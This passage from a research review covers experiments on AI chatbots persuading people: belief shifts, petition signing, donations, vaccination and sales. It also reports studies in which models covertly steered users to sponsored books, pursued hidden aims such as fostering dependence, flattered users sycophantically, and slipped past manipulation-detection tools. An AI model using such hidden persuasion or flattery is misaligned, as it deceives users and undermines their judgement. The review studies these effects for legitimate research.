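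In Hackenburg and colleagues' three attitude experiments, about 69% of participants returned. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and AI's lead remained after both reweighting and bounding. The equal rates are reassuring, but they would also occur if the AI drove away some people and attracted an equal number of others. Teng and colleagues lost only six participants, whose first ratings resembled everyone else's, but a comparison with so few people could detect only a very large difference.

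### Changing sides and changing strength

An average shift of 10 points can mean that many people crossed from opposition to support, or that existing supporters became surer of themselves. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measure these separately. They centre a 0 to 100 rating on zero, so that a belief x runs from −50 to 50, with its sign showing the side a person takes and its size showing how strongly they take it. The AI's side, a, is either 1 or −1. Then:

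belief switch = 1 if x before × x after < 0, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x after − x before)

If the AI argues in favour, someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the original scale switches sides with a shift of 10, while someone who moves from 60 to 90 shifts by 30 without switching.

In the experiment, 304 Americans each judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading a short AI response. Wu and colleagues sorted each pair of ratings into five categories. They also sorted the answers by which side participants thought the AI had taken, because people sometimes misread it.

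| Category | What the participant did | Share by AI's actual side | Share by perceived side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Already agreed, and became surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same rating | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

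The most common change was reinforcement of existing beliefs, so counting only the people who changed sides would miss it. Detailed responses in a neutral tone produced the most change overall, while very confident responses tended to change how strongly people held their beliefs but led fewer of them to change sides.

The experiment had no control group, so some of the reinforcement and deviation may be ordinary variation between two answers. The slider had no midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counted as changing sides. A visible mark showed participants their first answer, which may have encouraged them to stay near it.

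When a decision depends on a majority, the share of people who switch sides is the more useful measure. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of participants who had at first opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Participants whose ratings don't change may also have reacted to the chatbot in different ways. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) cite published transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment in which they found participants arguing back because they thought the chatbot was gullible. One complained that it took everything as "sunshine and rainbows". This person's ratings could show the same lack of change as those of someone who was bored. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to ask participants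 what they believe about the chatbot before it starts arguing, and to check whether those who resist come away with stronger false beliefs. Their examples illustrate how people resist but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Movement during the conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when a person's belief changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform that collects a new rating after every message from the persuader, which was GPT-5 in the experiments. A clustering algorithm sorted 84 people into two groups by the path their ratings took. In one group, of 44 people, ratings barely changed. In the other, of 40, they changed about eleven times as much on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the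 way back.

If this pattern holds more widely, the final rating understates people's largest shift, and the fading that follow-ups detect begins before the conversation ends. However, the algorithm will divide any set of people into groups, even if their persuadability varies smoothly, so the result does not establish that there are two kinds of people. Answering the same question after every message may also change the answers, by making people watch their own opinions or reminding them what the researchers want to know. The control group, which discussed subjects such as whether dogs are better than cats, seems to have had only nine members.

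Moore and colleagues also scored how much the AI relied on logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion among 32 of their participants and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The AI may have appealed to authority when someone was already resisting, so this does not show that such appeals reduce persuasion.

The turn-by-turn ratings let the team check simulated users. A language model with simple instructions to play the listener scored 65 out of 100 for how human its replies and belief changes looked, while real participants scored 80. A more elaborate simulation, which kept a set of linked beliefs and updated their probabilities after each message, scored 81. Another language model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a close match with individual people's ratings would be.

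### Better beliefs without better judgement

An AI can correct a person's false belief without improving their ability to spot other falsehoods. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested for this using news items, each a headline and an image, half real and half AI-generated. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. Of 105 recruits, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

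Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the AI discussion than before it, but the gain did not carry over to new items. When participants judged new items alone at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before that day's AI discussion, was 6.8 points lower in the last week than in the first, with an interval for the change of −15.3 to 1.7.

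Ratings at the start of a session are the better test of lasting skill, because tiredness and recent help cannot distort them. They suggest that skill improved little, if at all, and they show no clear decline. The sharper drop in ratings at the end of sessions may mean that people had come to rely on the AI, as Rani and colleagues suggest, and participants did agree with it more often as the weeks went by. But boredom or a harder set of items in the last week could have had the same effect, and no group did the same tasks without AI. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that these conversations built no lasting skill than that they damaged it.

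Many participants did not notice this. Over the month, 27% grew more confident that the AI was teaching them, according to Rani and colleagues' classification. Conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions were associated with better unaided detection of fakes afterwards, but the researchers tested many such correlations and did not randomize which conversations included guiding questions.

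The AI's help was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong. Participants who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. With an AI that made mistakes, the same willingness to follow it would have led some participants away from correct answers.

### Public deliberation as a standard

Most political questions have no agreed correct answer. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing AI's influence with that of a process many people already regard as legitimate. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The benchmark tests whether AI moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation does.

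The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models and told them to treat it as a discussion partner. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, support tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, since participants had no obvious way of knowing the results of the earlier polls.

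The AI conversations resembled the deliberative polls only in the direction they moved opinions. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Participants' opinions also became slightly more spread out after they talked to an AI, though not detectably more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that chatbots are more sycophantic than a group of political opponents.

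The case for this standard is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to discuss them. The standard also avoids treating every change of opinion as suspect, or every change towards the researchers' own views as progress. But someone has to choose the briefing material and the experts, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice is neutral. They add that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy and that the polls go out of date. A model that improved on the poll by supplying a fact the organisers had missed could also receive a lower score for doing so.

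A more basic problem is that the benchmark uses results to judge a process. A chatbot that lied to people could move their opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll and score as well as an honest one. Agreement with the polls therefore proves little about how a model changed opinions, though a model that moves them in the opposite direction deserves investigation, especially if the change would benefit its developer. Hewitt and colleagues themselves advise against training models to match the polls. Over half of the proposals also concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject on which a chatbot is hard to regard as neutral. And there is no poll to compare with for many of the personal decisions that people take to a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage.

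## Signatures, donations and other actions

A participant can move a slider towards "agree" without giving anything up. Campaigns and charities usually want more than agreement, such as a vote or a donation, and an experiment that records only ratings can't show whether a chatbot would persuade people to give it. Recording actions also makes it harder to explain the results as politeness towards the researchers, because a participant who gives away a bonus to please them loses money. The few experiments that record actions suggest that a chatbot can get people to take small actions quite easily, but that the arguments that change the most minds do not necessarily get the most people to act.

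### What an action costs

Measures of behaviour can be roughly ranked by how much they require of participants. Stating an intention requires the least. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, which AIhub (2026) describes, the researchers recorded opinions and voting intentions, so participants did not have to vote. Clicking once takes a second, and clicking a hundred times takes some patience. Giving up part of a bonus costs money, though often less than a pound. Signing a real petition with a real name and email address is free, but it links the person's name to a political cause and lets the organisers write to them. Some people would give up 50p more readily than their email address, so the order is not the same for everyone. Akbulut and colleagues used petitions and bonuses in their experiment at Google DeepMind.

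### Two petition experiments

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of political action. Its two preregistered experiments had 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults living in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions from groups such as the Electoral Reform Society and Compassion in World Farming.

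Participants first rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The fifth of them in the control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. For everyone else, the researchers told the AI to persuade the participant to sign without revealing this aim. Participants then rated the petition again and said whether they wished to sign it. Those who said yes could open the petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

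| Action | What it asked of participants | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Name, email address and consent to updates | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Donating from the study bonus | Part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicking to raise money for the organisation | Up to 100 clicks, worth 3p each | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
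| Directing charity money to the organisation | A choice between charities, at no personal cost | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |

The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The other effects were fairly consistent across petitions. The models, prompts and some of the petitions changed between the two experiments, so the increase in the effect on signing from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive.

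In the control group, nobody mentioned the petition during the chat or asked participants to sign it. The effect on signing therefore combines the effects of the AI's arguments, a reminder that the petition existed, and a direct request to sign. A short written appeal might have produced much of the same effect, but neither experiment included one.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies for getting people to act. One prompt, for example, told the AI to stir up empathy and outrage, another to help participants plan when and how they would sign, and another to lead them through a series of small commitments. A combined prompt let the AI choose among all the techniques. Signing rose by 23.7 points with the combined prompt, 21.2 with the planning prompt and 20.6 with the small-commitments prompt.

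The prompt that asked for facts about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points, although it was at or near the top for changing attitudes. In the first experiment, the facts prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but both raised signing by 12 or 13 points. Across the conditions in each experiment, the amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85), but its correlation with signing was close to zero. The claim-density explanation for AI's effect on attitudes may therefore not apply to actions.

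In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. This makes sense, because someone who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed their mind considerably but still has no reason to sign, whereas someone who starts at 6 can sign without changing their mind. A campaign that wants to mobilise its supporters could therefore gain a lot from a chatbot that barely affects attitudes.

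### What a correlation across conditions can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conditions that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of prompt each) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed detectably from zero.

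Thousands of people took part, but for this calculation each condition is a single data point. A standard approximation converts a correlation r across n points to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3).

Converted back to correlations, the limits give a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. To be statistically significant, a correlation must be above about 0.51 with 15 points and about 0.71 with eight. The results count against a near-perfect correlation between the two effects but are compatible with a moderate one.

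Chance errors in the data points make a real relationship look weaker still. The expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects),

where reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that is real. In the second experiment, the test for differences in signing between strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7. This implies that about 69% of the variation was real. Even if the attitude effects contained no error, a true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.5. The problem is probably worse in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people in each condition.

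A correlation between conditions does not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Attitudes and signing both rose relative to the control group, so the correlation also does not mean that attitude experiments are wrong about whether chatbots can influence people.

The comparison between prompts is better evidence of a gap between attitude change and signing. In the second experiment, the facts prompt produced a signing rate about 4 points lower than the average of the other seven prompts, and the team had preregistered its analysis of what information contributes. Ranking prompts by attitude change is therefore a poor guide to which will collect the most signatures. It remains uncertain whether the effects on attitudes and signing are entirely unrelated.

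### Donations to Save the Children

The last experiment in the series comparing AI with champion debaters measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and the rest had a neutral chat with an AI. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what individual donations achieve.

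The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 points, or about 21p (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (interval 1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers. Since nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors account for at most 6p of the AI's lead of nearly 15p, so most of the lead came from larger donations.

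The canvassers had to type, while the AI could write at full speed and length. The team did not repeat the slowed-down condition that had removed AI's lead over debaters. The result is therefore good evidence about fundraising by text chat, but weaker evidence about doorstep fundraising. People may also give away a bonus they have just received more readily than money from their own bank account.

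About four and a half months later, the researchers offered returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The difference between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the AI's original lead probably survived. A fading effect matters less for a single act than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the first donation even if the donor loses interest. It would matter a great deal for monthly giving, which depends on people staying willing to give.

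### Quiz answers with money at stake

Unlike quiz questions, donations and signatures have no correct answer, so they can't show whether the AI improved people's decisions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people each answered ten quiz questions with two possible answers and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts.

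Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so whether people gained or lost money by listening to Claude depended on which side it had to argue. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. Averaged over both kinds of question, accuracy with Claude was about 69%, almost the same as working alone.

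Claude's advantage over human persuaders, measured by how often quiz takers chose the promoted answer, began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about 1 point with each question. The decline occurred mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain this drop, because no similar drop appeared with human persuaders. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude, which they have little chance to do in a single conversation on one subject.

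In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised quiz takers' accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. Overall, quiz takers did not follow it detectably more often than they had followed paid human persuaders in the first experiment, so not all models showed an advantage over people.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may have come partly from using words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". In the experiments with debaters, however, AI used fewer such words than people and still persuaded more. Both quiz experiments also banned web searches, and people who can look up an answer may be harder to mislead.

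### Behaviour outside the study

As in the tests of attitudes, the researchers paid participants for their attention, and the actions cost them a few pounds at most. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to decisions such as vaccination. Field experiments on vaccination and shopping avoid some of these problems by recording what people do in ordinary life, but they don't show how much of the effect came from persuasive argument.

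*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,671 parents of girls at middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The vaccine protects against the human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer, and most families in China pay for it themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes either to two weeks with a chatbot that answered parents' questions or to the usual local promotion of the vaccine. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these parents had only booked; 1.3% of the chatbot group and 0.1% of the control group had daughters who had received the vaccine.

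Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and neither willingness nor confidence in the vaccine differed detectably between them. Judged by attitudes alone, the chatbot would have seemed to fail. About 70% of parents were already willing, which fits the petition finding that people who agree are the easiest to move to action. The chatbot may have helped by answering practical questions or by sending parents to a professional, since 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted one about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the control group. But the control group had no chatbot, so a reminder or a leaflet might have had some of the same effect.

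Online shops can record spending on a much larger scale. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments at a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that helped customers before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%, compared with a service that offered no live help at that stage. More people bought something, but the average size of a purchase hardly changed. AI-written advertising had no detectable effect on sales. Across the experiments, neither product returns nor customer ratings got worse, so there was no sign that shoppers regretted their purchases. The researchers could not separate the effect of persuading shoppers from the effect of informing them. A chatbot may sell a jacket, for example, just by telling a shopper that it comes in their size. One researcher worked for the platform, and two others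 were consultants to it.

No published field experiment seems to have tested whether a conversation with an AI changes turnout or the choice of candidate. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that companies are already training bots to sound like candidates and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once.

The nearest comparison is a national experiment during the 2018 American midterm elections, in which text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points (Northeastern Global News, 2026). If about half the electorate votes anyway, an experiment would need roughly 600,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Few research teams could contact that many voters, although a national campaign could.

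## Influence that users do not recognise as persuasion

A chatbot's position is plain when it argues for a higher minimum wage, but someone who asks it to recommend a holiday novel, or asks whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding, isn't expecting an argument and may not recognise one. Experiments on this kind of influence therefore need to record whether people noticed it, as well as how far it changed their choice or judgement.

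### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book after the study. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

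Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
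| Chat, active persuasion | Tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | Did the same, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement in the search results had no detectable effect, since 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which is close to chance. The clearest estimate of the effect of persuasion comes from comparing the first experiment's two unlabelled chat conditions, which used the same interface and put sponsored books in the same position. Active persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ detectably.

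The models praised sponsored books lavishly and described them in 67 more words on average. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were the most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book. The models' tactics depended on how each conversation developed, so the association does not prove that these two tactics caused users to choose sponsored books. Outright false claims were rare, so a check for factual errors would have missed most of the persuasion.

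To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% reported bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so the main difficulty was noticing the promotion at all. The score for the labelled condition may understate awareness, because participants who saw a "Sponsored" label may not have regarded open promotion as bias.

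Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no detectable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money. The null result is weak support for that conclusion. With about 400 people in each condition, the difference between any two conditions has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. Most people in every condition also preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have cared much about their choice of book.

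The test is also wrong for judging harm, because it compares the book with a dollar instead of with the book the person would have chosen without steering. Someone might happily keep a decent thriller and never learn that there was a better one.

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition and by 3.2 points with placement in chat, but did not change detectably with search. Salvi and colleagues call these drops modest. However, only about a third of participants had kept their book before the reveal, so a 5-point drop means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their mind.

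### Advice with a hidden aim

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in advice that was more personal and consequential than the choice of a novel, on subjects such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Their 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain each picked a realistic question, then discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns.

In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden aim. The aim was either harmful, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as encouraging that person to rely on it less. The model either tailored its advice to the participant's background or gave generic advice. The two comparison conditions, one tailored and one generic, had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For a question about whether to start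 investing, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. The researchers told participants about the hidden aims only at the end.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most. They had GPT-4o apply the tools to every transcript. One tool lists unethical strategies, and whether GPT-4o found any of them in a conversation was almost unrelated to the size of the change in belief. GPT-4o's rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a correlation of only 0.14 with that change. Models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but they systematically underestimated its size.

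The test measured the absolute size of the change, ignoring its direction. Someone who recognised the chatbot's hidden aim and moved 20 points away from it counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. Careless answers also counted as change. If the difference between people's two ratings is due only to chance, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average absolute change is still 12 points. The tools may have failed partly because some of the change they were meant to predict was noise.

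The study therefore provides better evidence about detection tools than about how much hidden aims influence people. For evidence of that influence, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. A hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological tactics.

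### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic chatbot can influence users without having a hidden aim. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

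The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o and discussed it for eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the model's instructions were to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

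People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined being someone from the Reddit posts and read a single reply. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

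Participants also rated the approving version's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They called it objective or fair about as often as other participants said this of the critical version, so there is little sign that they recognised the flattery. These ratings do not measure whether such preferences lead to attachment over weeks.

The experiments had no neutral comparison. In principle, the approving chatbot could have had no effect, and the whole difference could have come from people who heard that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

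Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political subjects such as gun control and abortion, with 3,285 participants and a control condition. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that an agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.7 points more extreme than in the control condition, while a disagreeable one made them 2.3 points less extreme. The agreeable chatbot also made people about 4 points more certain. Its effect on extremity was therefore about half of the difference between the two chatbots. The same may be true of personal quarrels, but the two settings differ too much to assume so.

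People in these experiments considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, but the agreeable one was making people more extreme. Researchers who relied on a survey question about bias would therefore have identified the wrong chatbot.

### How selective evidence makes people surer

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of flattery from that of the facts that came with it. When the chatbots could use facts, the agreeable one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did. Without facts, their effects on attitudes did not differ detectably. The one-sided choice of facts explained why attitudes became more extreme, though people enjoyed the conversation because of the validation.

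*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically why even a perfectly logical person would respond in this way. The analysis concerns a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, when the user takes them for a fair sample of the world. For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (probability of the examples if the user is right ÷ their probability if the alternative is right).

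Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind some numbers. Her guess is "even numbers", but she considers the real rule, "any whole number", equally likely. A fair sample would soon include an odd number and prove her guess wrong, but a sycophantic chatbot shows her only even ones. Each fits the real rule but is twice as likely under her guess, so correct reasoning from three of them raises the odds in favour of her guess from 1:1 to 8:1, and her confidence in it from 50% to 89%.

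In the paper's experiment, an unmodified GPT chatbot had effects indistinguishable from those of one told to supply confirming evidence. The confidence of the unmodified chatbot's 105 users rose by an average of 5.4 points. This appears to conflict with the political experiments, where Iyer reports that GPT-4o without special instructions did not detectably increase extremity. One possible explanation is that developers have trained chatbots to be more even-handed about gun control than about a number puzzle. The experiments may also have used different versions of the model.

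The standard test of persuasion would miss this kind of influence, because a sycophantic chatbot takes whatever side the user is already on. If it moves someone from 70 to 80 in support of gun control, a test that scores only movement towards the opposing view records nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, a better measure is

change in extremity = |rating after − 50| − |rating before − 50|.

This measure gives 10 points both to someone who moves from 70 to 80 and to someone who moves from 30 to 20. It still can't detect a change in people who began at 0 or 100. Their certainty may rise, which is a reason to measure certainty separately. In a personal conflict there may be no policy statement to rate, so Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and what they intended to do.

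### Writing suggestions

An AI can also influence people by helping them to express themselves. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Jakesch and colleagues, reports the original experiment of this kind, in which 1,506 participants completed a social media writing task. A control group wrote without help, while the others received one-sided suggestions from a language model. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

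The change in the posts is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who accepts a suggested sentence to save typing will produce a more one-sided post. The survey answers are stronger evidence, because participants gave them without the assistant.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues later tested biased autocomplete with more than 2,500 people and a wider range of social issues. Attitudes again moved in the direction of the bias, and most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Suggestions shown during writing had a larger effect than similar material that people simply read, so exposure to the arguments can't fully explain the change. People may come to believe something partly because they have just written it.

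### Warmth and familiar examples

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a friendly tone makes a chatbot more persuasive. The 407 participants were told about an invented city that was deciding how to pay for flood barriers. They read an expert recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts, and decided again.

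The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version added greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. It also either explained the arguments in general terms or applied them to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The researchers call this second approach contextualisation.

The neutral assistant with general explanations was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualisation made it less persuasive. Adding both restored its persuasiveness but did not raise it above the plain version's. A cheerful greeting may seem out of place in a discussion of flood risk, and users who are told that the next explanation draws on their background in nursing may see this as a sales technique. These are guesses, since the experiment did not test why the additions failed.

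Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as a change in people's confidence in the experts, and reliance as a change in their decision. In every condition, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably affected how many did. But every participant talked to an assistant, so there is no way to tell how many would have changed their decision without one.

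The warmth in this experiment was superficial, and praising a question is different from approving of the person who asked it. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and approval separately in one of their scenario experiments. Replying in the tone of a close friend did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but approving of their conduct had a large effect on both. A test that varies only tone may therefore miss most of a flattering chatbot's influence.

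### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

People might learn from experience which assistants to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, one group's assistant always argued for the correct answer, while another group's always argued for the wrong one. The fifth discussion tested how much participants relied on their advisor after that experience.

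When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the record made no difference in that case. Trust tended to start high, rather than build up as an assistant proved helpful, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

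The researchers chose questions on which intuition is unreliable, and students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, people became warier of Claude after it argued against answers they were confident in. People can apparently learn to distrust a bad advisor if they have some independent way of checking its advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may never have such a check, because nobody can tell them how the alternative would have gone.

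### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A week earlier, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how far this knowledge protects people. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies for which earlier experiments had found strong persuasive effects. A third of participants saw no label, and a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and orders not to reveal its goal.

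Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and the estimated difference was well within that range. Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of them in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

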